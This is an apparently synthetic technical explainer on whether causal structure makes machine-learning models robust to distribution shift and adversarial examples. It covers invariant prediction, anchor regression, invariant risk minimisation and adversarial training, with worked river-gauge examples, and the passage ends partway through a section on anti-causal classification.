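# Does causal structure inside a model make it more robust to adversarial attacks and distribution shift?

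## What causal structure inside a model means, and what it is supposed to protect against

Machine-learning models make predictions about new data using statistical associations learned from training data. Their accuracy often falls under distribution shift, when the new data come from a different place, time or population. It can also collapse on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the model get them wrong. One proposed remedy for both problems draws on causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from mere associations, and gives the model internal parts that match the causes at work in the world. Whether this works depends a good deal on what "match" means, and the literature uses "causal structure" for at least four different things.

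### Cows and grass

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed how a commercial image-labelling service handled photographs of cows in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned the case into a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. If most pictures of cows show green pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts, a network can classify nearly all its training pictures correctly by labelling green ones "cow" and beige ones "camel".

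The association between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but can vanish or reverse elsewhere. As *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out, detecting grass is a successful strategy as long as the cows are standing on grass. Large models make this kind of mistake too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 types of spurious correlation from the errors of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and tested 15 vision-language models on questions built around them. The best model reached 37.1% accuracy. The questions come from known failures, so this figure doesn't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of spurious correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%.

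Suppose annotators label each picture with the animal they see. If someone paints a camel over the cow, the annotator writes a different label, so the animal's shape is a causal feature, an input that is a cause of the thing predicted. If someone replaces the grass with sand, the label stays the same. Both changes are interventions, meaning that someone sets one variable from outside. The process that places animals in front of backgrounds and the process that turns a picture into a label are separate mechanisms. Taking cows to the beach changes the first mechanism but not the second.

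### Structural causal models

A structural causal model makes this vocabulary exact. It has one equation per variable, which Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write as

$$X_i := f_i(\mathbf{PA}_i, U_i)$$

where $\mathbf{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ and $U_i$ for noise, independent across variables. Each equation is a mechanism. An intervention replaces one or more equations, either with a constant (a hard intervention) or with a different function or noise term (a soft one), while the rest stay as they are.

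Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1)$$

$X_1$ could be rainfall, $Y$ the height of a river, and $X_2$ the reading on a slightly noisy gauge. A model can predict the river's height from rainfall, which is a causal feature, and from the gauge reading, which is an anti-causal feature because it is an effect of the height. Least-squares regression on rainfall alone gives a coefficient of 1 for any $\sigma^2$. Regression on both features gives rainfall a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and the gauge a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, so the best weights change with $\sigma^2$.

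When the training data has $\sigma^2 = 10$, the two-feature predictor puts about 0.91 of its weight on the gauge and has a mean squared error of 0.91. The causal predictor, which uses rainfall alone, has an error of 10, eleven times as large. If $\sigma^2$ then falls to 0.1 and neither predictor is retrained, the two-feature predictor has an error of 0.83 and the causal predictor 0.1. If the gauge then breaks and sticks at a million, which is an intervention the original paper allows, the two-feature predictor misses by about 900,000, while the causal predictor's error does not change. In this example, the causal predictor is the only one whose worst-case error stays finite. More general theorems give this result under certain conditions.

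Ordinary training picks the two-feature predictor. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the parameters that give the lowest average error on the training data,

$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{loss}\big(y_j, g(x_j)\big)$$

and nothing in that average distinguishes a gauge from a cause. Passively collected data cannot settle the matter either. Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2023), in *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality*, review a theorem by which two causal models can, in general, agree on every probability one could observe and still disagree about what an intervention would do. High accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution is therefore compatible with the wrong causal structure.

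### Four meanings of the phrase

In the narrowest sense, (a), a model has causal structure if it predicts only from causes of the target, as the rainfall predictor does. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a credit score computed from an applicant's debts and address. Applicants can raise their score by paying off debt, which probably makes repayment likelier, or by moving to a richer neighbourhood, which probably does not. A score that uses only causal features is harder to game.

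Other researchers mean (b), an internal code that separates information relevant to the label from information that isn't. An encoder, the part of a model that turns pixels into internal variables, might represent an object's identity in some components and its pose in others, so that unfamiliar poses cause fewer errors. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) pursues a version of this, a compact summary that keeps information about the target and suppresses spurious variation. Separate components need not be statistically independent, since forks and knives often appear together but the code should still represent them as two things.

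Meaning (c) concerns the direction in which the model works. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, observe that a great deal of classification runs from effect to cause. A person intends to write a 7, the intention drives the hand, and the hand produces an image, so the label $Y$ causes the image $X$. They recommend modelling $P(X \mid Y)$, how each digit produces images, and then inverting it with Bayes' rule:

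$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}$$

A model that does this is a generative classifier. Its appeal is that $P(X \mid Y)$ describes a single mechanism, whereas $P(Y \mid X)$ also depends on how often each digit occurs and becomes inaccurate when those frequencies change.

In (d), the structure lies in the architecture, which consists of modules that each do the job of one mechanism. *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2017) trained a set of expert networks that competed for transformed images until each specialised in undoing some of the transformations. A module need not resemble the process it stands for. Schölkopf and colleagues imagine a gain control in the visual system that compensates for changes in daylight. It is physically nothing like the sun and clouds that cause those changes, but it fills their role in the model.

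These meanings can conflict. If the label of a handwritten 7 is the digit the writer intended, no pixel causes it, so a predictor restricted to causes would have nothing to use. Yet handwritten digits are the standard example for generative classifiers. If annotators instead labeled the finished images, the pixels would be causes of the labels. Both processes can produce the same images and labels, so the data alone may not reveal which features are causal. A modular network can also have separate modules for grass and animal shapes and still base its answer on the grass.

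### Every network has some causal structure

Every neural network has causal structure in a trivial sense, because the values in each layer are functions of the values before them, and an engineer can overwrite any of them and see how the output changes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) treats networks this way, applying the formal definitions of causal model and intervention to them. The informative questions are therefore which causal structure a network has and whether that structure corresponds to anything outside the network.

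Researchers test the first part with causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a simple causal diagram correctly describes what a network computes. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), saying that a network has a particular causal structure means that it satisfies a set of counterfactual statements about interventions. To test this, researchers run the network on one input, replace the value of some internal part with the value it took on a second input, and check whether the output matches the diagram's output after the same swap. If the outputs match for all pairs of inputs, the diagram is a faithful abstraction of the network.

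But the tester supplies the diagram, as *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) stresses, and a diagram that accurately describes a network can still be wrong about the world. A classifier that reads greenness and outputs "cow" would pass the swap test perfectly against the diagram "greenness → cow". *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) states a more demanding ideal, a model whose explicit causal structure between interpretable variables reflects that of the phenomenon. Any robustness would have to come from this match between the model and the phenomenon, which passing the swap test does not establish.

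### Kinds of shift

The standard categories of distribution shift differ in which part of the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes these categories as formulas.

| Shift | Changes | Stays fixed | With cows and camels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (inputs) | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Cows appear on beaches; annotators label as before |
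| Label shift (frequencies) | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | Camels become more common; pictures of each animal look as before |
| Concept shift (labelling mechanism) | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X)$ | New annotators stop counting calves as cows |

The causal direction suggests which row to expect. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls covariate shift the natural assumption when inputs cause labels, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the factorisation $P(Y)P(X \mid Y)$ suits problems where labels cause inputs. But some shifts can fit none of the three rows. For example, if labels cause images and a new camera alters $P(X \mid Y)$, then $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ will usually both change.

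A classifier can fail on new inputs even when $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed. The cow on the beach is a covariate shift, since an annotator would still write "cow", but the classifier gets it wrong. Schölkopf and colleagues warned in 2012 that, with finite data, training may favour a simple function that fits well where the training inputs were dense and badly where the new ones are. If we consider only the background, the same example is a concept shift, because the probability of a cow given sand has changed. Much of the causal programme tries to find variables whose relation to the label stays the same.

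### Bounded attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example also comes from a changed distribution, but an attacker chooses the change separately for each input, using knowledge of the model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) fix a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations, usually the $\ell_\infty$ ball, which lets each pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$. A common bound for small colour images is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. An attacker using projected gradient descent computes how changing each pixel would affect the model's loss, changes all the pixels slightly in the directions that raise the loss, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats.

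Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training loop:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, the inner step searches for the most damaging perturbations, and the outer step updates the parameters $\theta$ so that the model classifies the perturbed images correctly. Adversarial training makes no causal assumptions, so it is the natural method to compare with a causally designed defence. Its protection is only partial. In 2017 it reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that robust models on CIFAR-10 reach 27–64% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and 82–94% without an attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes some loss of accuracy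 on unaltered images as a common trade-off of adversarial training.

### How to measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of correct answers on the same inputs under a stated attack. It is specific to that attack, since a weaker attack yields a higher figure for the same model. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on new data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution accuracy is the share on data from a different distribution. The shift gap, which measures the change in accuracy under distribution shift, is out-of-distribution accuracy minus in-distribution accuracy.

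The main experiment by Beery and colleagues illustrates these measures. They trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, then tested it at the sites it had trained on and at nine new sites in the same region. Accuracy was 80.9% at the known sites (in-distribution) and 59.0% at the new ones (out-of-distribution), a shift gap of −22 points. When they cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background, accuracy rose to 91.9% and 80.4%, and the gap halved to −11 points. But the relative increase in errors from known to new sites grew from 115% with full pictures to 140% with crops. Whether cropping made the classifier more robust therefore depends on the measure. Cropping also improved accuracy at the known sites, so we can't attribute the whole gain at the new sites to a weaker dependence on background.

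### The hypothesis

Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect carries no information about how the causes are distributed, and that a change in one is no reason to think the other has changed. Their example is splicing, the cutting and joining of genetic transcripts. The basic machinery is plausibly much the same across species whose genomes differ, so a causal model of splicing might still work on a different species.

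They say that they prove no theorems, and their data bear more on the independence assumption than on robustness. If the distribution of causes contains no information about the mechanism, extra unlabelled inputs should help a learner that predicts causes from effects but not one that predicts effects from causes. In published regression results, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven data sets that they judged anti-causal (p = 0.016) and made no significant difference on the nine they judged causal (p = 0.65). This supports the assumption only modestly, because they sorted the data sets by their own judgement.

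By 2021 Schölkopf and colleagues had generalised the idea to many variables as the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which the process that generates the data consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". They derive from it the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms. They illustrate both ideas with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, where the distributions of altitude differ but altitude affects temperature in much the same way. A model that learns $P(\text{altitude})$ and $P(\text{temperature} \mid \text{altitude})$ separately in one country can reuse the second factor in the other, whereas a model that learns $P(\text{temperature})$ and $P(\text{altitude} \mid \text{temperature})$ has to relearn both.

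The argument for causal structure is that the world consists of separate mechanisms and a shift alters few of them, so a model whose parts match the mechanisms will have few parts out of date. This could help in two ways. If the prediction doesn't use the altered mechanism, such as the broken gauge for the rainfall predictor, the model needs no retraining. If the prediction does depend on it, accuracy drops, but retraining one or two parts should be enough to fix it. A model can have the second benefit without the first, and someone who measures accuracy only right after the shift won't see that the model is easy to fix.

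The premises are weaker than the word "principle" suggests. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) calls the independence of mechanisms an informal principle and lists several different formalisations. Current work mostly assumes sparsity. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) builds it into a prior that favours small probabilities of change, and *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) requires that each mechanism differ between two contexts with probability below one half. Sparsity also depends on having the right variables. A change in lighting is one change among the causal variables but alters every pixel in the image, so a model that receives pixels needs an encoder that still works under the new light before its well-matched parts can help.

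The 2021 paper also considers an alternative to causal structure, which is to train a very large model on data so varied that few shifts remain unfamiliar. It acknowledges that bigger models and data sets can often beat out-of-distribution benchmarks in the short term. But it argues that nobody can check in advance whether the data were varied enough, and that if they were not, the error on an unseen shift may be arbitrarily large. It also argues that where the causal assumptions hold, a learner that ignores them should do worse than one that uses them.

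## What theorems prove about causal predictors under distribution shift

When the input is a fixed list of measured variables, a predictor that uses the target's direct causes provably has the lowest worst-case error, provided that the shift doesn't change the mechanism that produces the target. This guarantee applies only to the worst case. Later work covers milder shifts and cases where nobody knows in advance which variables are the causes.

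### The worst-case theorem

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that interventions on variables other than the target $Y$ don't change the equation for $Y$, so the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same. An environment is a set of conditions under which someone collects data, such as one hospital or one experimental batch. A set of inputs is an invariant set if the distribution of $Y$ given those inputs is the same in every environment.

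Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove what an invariant set is worth for prediction. Let $S$ be an invariant set and let $\mathcal{P}$ contain every test distribution in which $Y$ given $X_S$ behaves as it did in training. Everything else may change, apart from a technical condition on densities. Then the predictor that uses only $S$ minimises the largest error that any distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ can cause:

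$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S] \in \arg\min_{f}\ \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big]$$

For any competing predictor and any distribution in $\mathcal{P}$, we can construct a second distribution that keeps the causes and the target as they are but replaces all the other inputs with random values that carry no information about either. This new distribution also belongs to $\mathcal{P}$. Under it, the competitor's error is at least as large as the causal predictor's, because only the causes help predict the target. The causal predictor has the same error under both distributions because it ignores the replaced inputs. The competitor's worst-case error over $\mathcal{P}$ is therefore at least as large as the causal predictor's.

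The theorem requires invariance rather than causation. The direct causes of $Y$ form an invariant set if nobody intervenes on $Y$, but other sets can also be invariant, and some of them predict $Y$ better.

### When the causal predictor wins

Return to the river, where rainfall $X_1$ drives the height $Y$, and suppose that the scale $a$ of the gauge $X_2$ can change:

$$Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = aY + N_2$$

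Rainfall and both noise terms have variance 1, and $a = 1$ in training. The causal predictor is $X_1$, and its mean squared error is 1 whatever happens to the gauge. Least-squares regression on both inputs gives the full predictor $(X_1 + X_2)/2$. Its error at scale $a$ is

$$\frac{(1-a)^2 + (2-a)^2 + 1}{4}$$

| Gauge scale $a$ | Causal predictor | Full predictor, trained at $a=1$ | Full predictor, retrained at the new $a$ |
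|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The causal predictor is more accurate than the full predictor only under large shifts, when $a$ is below about 0.38 or above about 2.62. If the gauge's sensitivity halves or doubles, the full predictor is still more accurate.

The last column shows how much accuracy the causal predictor gives up in exchange for the guarantee. A reversed gauge ($a = -1$) is as informative as a correct one to anyone who knows it is reversed, and a retrained predictor would have half the causal predictor's error. The causal predictor is the best possible one only at $a = 0$, the case used in the proof above, where the gauge shows pure noise. Its guarantee is useful to someone who can't find out what $a$ will be.

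Worst cases may also be rare. If $a$ varies around its training value of 1 with variance $v$, the full predictor's expected error is $0.5 + v/2$, so it does better on average than the causal predictor unless the standard deviation of $a$ exceeds 1, its training value. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a general version of this for models with the same structure. If the coefficient that links the target to its effect varies around zero from task to task, regression on pooled data never has a lower expected error than the causal predictor. If it varies around some other value, their guarantee for the causal predictor holds only once the variance is large enough. Whether to prefer the causal predictor therefore depends on how much the non-causal relationships vary, which can't be read from the causal graph alone.

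### What the theorem assumes

The predictor must use all the direct causes. According to Peters and colleagues, a set that leaves out a direct cause, or that contains indirect causes in place of direct ones, may not be invariant. Hidden common causes create a similar problem. Suppose an unmeasured variable $H$ raises both $X_1$ and $Y$, with $X_1 = H + N_1$ and $Y = X_1 + H + N_Y$, where $H$, $N_1$ and $N_Y$ are independent and have variance 1. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ gives a coefficient of 1.5, although raising $X_1$ by one unit raises $Y$ by only one. If someone then sets $X_1$ independently of $H$, the coefficient of 1.5 is wrong, even though $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and the equation for $Y$ hasn't changed.

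Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, found that ridge and lasso regression can partly correct for hidden common causes. Both methods shrink coefficients to avoid fitting noise, but the shrinkage can also bring the coefficients closer to the causal ones, even with unlimited data. He asks readers not to quote this result without its strong assumptions, which include a particular random process that generates both the inputs and the hidden influence. Cross-validation, the usual way to decide how much to shrink, doesn't help here because it only measures prediction within one distribution.

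The mechanism of $Y$, including its noise, must also stay the same in the test environment. The previous section's version of the river example broke this condition because the noise in the height changed. That changed the causal predictor's error, although its coefficient stayed correct. Researchers can check for invariance across the training environments, but not in an environment from which they have no labels. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call invariance in the test environment a strong assumption, and believe that no nontrivial result about unseen domains is possible without one like it.

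Finally, the learned relationship has to hold for values of the causes that are missing from the training data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues mostly assume that it is linear, so a line fitted in one range extends to any other. A neural network's fit is not guaranteed to extend this way, so Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, assume that the training environments together cover every possible value of the causal factors. This condition is hard to meet for images, and the theorem guarantees nothing about a neural network's predictions on causal inputs unlike any in its training data.

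### Finding an invariant set in data

Peters and colleagues developed a procedure, invariant causal prediction, for cases where nobody knows the causes. It works as follows:

1. For every subset of the inputs, test whether the relationship between that subset and $Y$ is the same in all training environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Return the inputs that appear in every subset that is left.

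If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% the output contains only direct causes. This is because the test accepts the true set of causes with at least that probability, and when it does, the intersection of all accepted sets can't contain anything outside the true set. The guarantee holds even if the environments provide little information, but the procedure may then return no variables.

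Take the river again, with two training environments in which the gauge has scale 1 and 0.5. There are four subsets to test.

| Inputs used | Best predictor at $a=1$ (error) | Best predictor at $a=0.5$ (error) | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2) | 0 (2) | Yes |
| Rainfall | $X_1$ (1) | $X_1$ (1) | Yes |
| Gauge | $0.67X_2$ (0.67) | $0.67X_2$ (1.33) | No, the errors differ |
| Both | $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ (0.5) | $0.8X_1 + 0.4X_2$ (0.8) | No |

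The empty set and rainfall both pass the invariance test but share no inputs, so invariant causal prediction identifies no causes. To identify any, it would need an environment in which rainfall also changed. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues want to predict rather than identify causes, so instead of intersecting the invariant subsets, they choose the one with the lowest validation error, which here is rainfall. A subset chosen this way can include non-causal inputs, and there is no guarantee on its error in a new environment unless it remains invariant there.

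Both procedures test every subset of the inputs, which is feasible for ten inputs but not for a hundred. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues offer a greedy search for larger problems. Neither procedure includes a method for handling pixel inputs.

### Anchor regression for bounded shifts

If the gauge can drift but will never reverse, protection against every conceivable gauge is more than anyone needs. *Anchor regression* (2018) offers a compromise. It uses an anchor $A$, a variable that originates outside the system and records why the data differ, such as the time period or the experimental batch. Write $R_b = Y - b^\top X$ for the error of a linear predictor with weights $b$. Anchor regression chooses

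$$b^{\gamma} = \arg\min_b\ \mathbb{E}\big[(R_b - \mathbb{E}[R_b \mid A])^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[R_b \mid A]^2\big]$$

The first term is the part of the error unrelated to the anchor, and the second is the part that the anchor predicts. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalises errors that vary with the anchor more heavily, which protects against larger shifts of the same kind as those in training.

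Suppose that the gauge keeps its scale of 1 but that each batch of readings has its own offset, so that $X_2 = Y + A + N_2$. The offset $A$ averages zero and has variance 1 in training. The best weights turn out to be

$$b_2 = \frac{1}{2+\gamma}, \qquad b_1 = 1 - b_2$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the gauge gets a weight of one third. The gauge's weight falls towards zero as $\gamma$ grows, so in this example the method moves smoothly from ordinary regression to the causal predictor. If we expect offsets up to twice as large as in training, $\gamma = 4$ is the right setting, because the squared offsets are up to four times as large.

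| Predictor | Error at training offsets | Error at offsets twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression ($\gamma=1$) | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma=4$) | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Causal predictor ($\gamma \to \infty$) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Anchor regression gives up a little accuracy under training conditions but has the lowest error of the three under the larger shift. It also requires weaker assumptions than inferring causal effects does. However, it protects only against shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, so if no training batch had an offset, $\gamma$ would have no shift to multiply. The user also has to guess how large future shifts will be.

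### Invariant risk minimisation and its failures

The methods so far choose among measured variables. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, tries to learn invariant features from raw inputs such as images. It trains an encoder $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top of it. With $R^e$ as the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

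The constraint requires one classifier to be the best for the encoded features in every training environment. An encoder that passes on greenness should violate the constraint, because the best weight on greenness depends on how often the cows in each environment stand on grass. Solving the constrained problem exactly is impractical, so IRMv1 instead fixes the classifier at a scalar multiplier of 1 and adds a penalty that grows when changing the multiplier would lower the loss in some environment.

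The constraint is too easy to satisfy when there are few training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves, for a linear classification model, that if the training environments don't outnumber the spurious features, some predictor that uses those features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best predictor without them. IRM would then select the wrong predictor even with unlimited data.

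In the river example, suppose there are two gauges, with scales 1 and 2 in the first environment and 2 and 1 in the second. Each gauge is unstable, but the sum of their readings is three times the river's height plus noise in both environments. A predictor that combines rainfall with this sum satisfies the constraint and has an error of 0.18, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. If both gauges then reverse, the first predictor's error rises to 4.4. In the linear model, such accidental combinations always exist when there are many spurious features and only a handful of environments.

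In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show that the practical linear version of IRM can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems modelled on IRM's motivating examples. It can then generalise worse to new environments than ERM, which IRM was meant to improve on. They trace this failure to a large gap between the linear version and the full objective, and find that small samples worsen the problem.

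A bad predictor can satisfy even the full constraint. In the table of four subsets above, the best weight on the gauge alone is 0.67 in both environments, so a predictor that ignores rainfall satisfies the constraint. Its average error is 1, the same as the causal predictor's, and with slightly more noise in the river's height, IRM would choose a predictor that relies almost entirely on the gauge. If the gauge reverses, the gauge-only predictor has an error of 6, compared with 2.9 for ERM on the pooled data. Invariant causal prediction would have rejected the gauge-only predictor because its errors differ in size between the two environments, which IRM does not check.

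IRM may also enforce the wrong kind of invariance. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish three causal structures and match each to a different condition on the encoded features $\Phi(X)$:

- If the label causes the inputs, $\Phi(X)$ should be independent of the environment given the label.
- If the inputs cause the label and a hidden variable affects the inputs, the label should be independent of the environment given $\Phi(X)$.
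- If a hidden variable affects both the label and some of its effects, $\Phi(X)$ should be independent of the environment outright.

IRM's constraint is closest to the second condition. Enforcing the first condition when the second is correct can remove the causal signal, because the causes may vary between environments even among examples with the same label. This is a serious problem for image data, where people can reasonably disagree about whether the label causes the image, as with the handwritten digits. Behnam and Wang propose learning which condition fits, but they have to assume that the training environments vary enough to distinguish the three structures.

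Vuong and colleagues think unrealistic assumptions about training environments explain why methods in this family have not consistently beaten ERM in practice. The guarantees require training environments that together cover all combinations of causal and spurious factors, which nobody can verify from a few environments. The extra penalty can also prevent a model from being optimal on the training environments, as it must be to be optimal everywhere.

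### Adding a few labelled examples

All of these results assume that the learner sees no labels from the new distribution, but often a few are available. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines when causal knowledge still helps a learner that has those few labels.

They illustrate the problem with two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer. The disease $Y$ is the sum of causes $X_1$ and $X_2$ plus noise, and each symptom, $X_3$ and $X_4$, equals $Y$ plus noise, with all variances equal to 1. In a new group of patients, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each shift by an amount $t$, while the mechanism of $X_4$ stays as it was. A predictor trained on the old patients then has the following errors:

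| Inputs used | Error on the new patients |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| All four inputs | $1/3 + t^2/9$ |

The predictor in the second row is also invariant, and its error is half that of the purely causal one for every value of $t$. The all-input predictor has the lowest error of the three until $t$ reaches about 1.22. Suppose the old data came from two groups that differ only in $X_1$. Invariant causal prediction then correctly identifies $X_1$ as a cause but can't establish that $X_2$ is one. The error of a predictor that uses only $X_1$ grows without limit as $t$ grows, because $X_2$ shifts too. So a method that is guaranteed not to name false causes may still lead to inaccurate predictions. IRM does no better here, since it is the same as the all-input predictor.

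In the general setting, causal knowledge supplies a list of candidate subsets, and the learner trains one linear predictor per subset on plentiful old data. It then uses $n$ labelled examples from the new distribution to decide among them. Kostin and colleagues give a procedure that first discards candidates clearly worse than a model trained on the new examples alone, then repeatedly averages the remaining candidates and drops those that lie too far from the average. With enough old data and a limited change in the inputs, it matches a good candidate if the others have a higher error on the new distribution by at least about

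$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{n}$$

With 16 candidates and 100 labelled examples, the procedure requires a difference of about 0.03, ignoring constants. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled examples may require a difference on the order of the square root of that figure, or 0.17. The procedure also never does much worse than ignoring the old data, but it needs a minimum number of labelled examples, roughly proportional to the number of inputs.

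No algorithm can do fundamentally better, at least with two candidates. Kostin and colleagues prove that if the two candidates' errors differ by $\Delta$ and there are fewer than about $1/\Delta$ labelled examples, then for any algorithm there are cases where it has a constant probability of being at least $\Delta/8$ worse than the best linear predictor. This holds even with unlimited old data. They leave open whether the logarithm is necessary when there are many candidates.

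This favours causal knowledge under large shifts, because the extra error of a non-invariant predictor grows with $t^2$ and a few examples beyond the minimum sample size are enough to rule it out. In simulations of the skin-cancer example with four labelled examples, the procedure did well under small and large shifts but did worse than the stable invariant predictor under medium ones, where the candidates are hard to tell apart. Using eight examples removed much of this problem. Larger shifts do not make it easier in the same way to choose between two invariant predictors, because the difference in their errors does not grow with the shift.

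### When spurious correlations are removable at all

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether any algorithm could separate invariant from spurious features, given data from several environments. It distinguishes whether the data contain enough information from whether there is enough computing time to extract it.

Whether there is enough information depends on how differently the environments treat the spurious features. Zhou and colleagues measure this with a diversity parameter $\gamma$ (unrelated to the one in anchor regression). In the river example it reflects how much the gauge's scale varies. If the scale is the same in every training environment, the invariant part can't be identified from any amount of data. If it varies, then in a linear model with $d$ dimensions, $k$ of them invariant, the number of samples needed per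 environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{(\text{number of environments}) \times \gamma^2}$$

Doubling the diversity of the environments cuts the number of samples needed to a quarter, while doubling the number of environments halves the samples needed from each and leaves the total unchanged. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. The formula assumes that the environments together disturb every spurious direction. The general condition for this requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, so a problem with 20 features, 4 of them invariant, needs 17 environments. Fewer can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

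Zhou and colleagues' result on computing time assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a hidden combination of a few predictive features among many. They construct cases with only two environments and a single invariant direction, where an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate number of samples but no efficient algorithm can succeed if the assumption is true. In that case, invariant learning can fail even with enough data and the correct objective.

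Their experiments on synthetic data show a similar gap, though on easier instances than those in the proof. Exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best efficient method to select features with the same accuracy. It's feasible for finding 4 invariant features among 20, which means trying 4,845 subsets, but finding 10 among 100 would mean trying about 17 trillion. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 improved selection accuracy from 20% to 100%.

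The hardness result applies to the worst case, and Zhou and colleagues also identify conditions under which efficient methods work well. In one, each spurious feature's correlation with the label changes noticeably between environments while the invariant features' correlations stay stable, so a simple screen can separate the two kinds of feature. They suggest measuring these changes first. If the changes are small, collecting data from more varied environments will usually help more than collecting more data from similar ones.

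## Why the argument is weaker for adversarial attacks

The worst-case theorem protects a causal predictor against changes in the inputs it ignores. Applied to adversarial examples, the same reasoning would run as follows:

1. Attacks work by changing features that don't cause the label.
2. A causally structured model ignores those features.
3. Therefore attacks on such a model fail.

The argument is valid, but both premises are doubtful. A model can also be easy to attack even when all of its inputs are true causes.

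### Classifying by searching through causes

*Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) contains the most optimistic version of the argument. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf imagine a classifier with a perfect simulator of how causes produce images. To classify a photograph of a cat, the classifier renders every object in a large library from every angle until one rendering reproduces the photograph, then returns that object's name. If nothing matches, it gives no answer. They conclude that this procedure "cannot be fooled" if the simulator is deterministic and the list of possible causes is finite. The conclusion also requires that objects of different classes never produce the same image.

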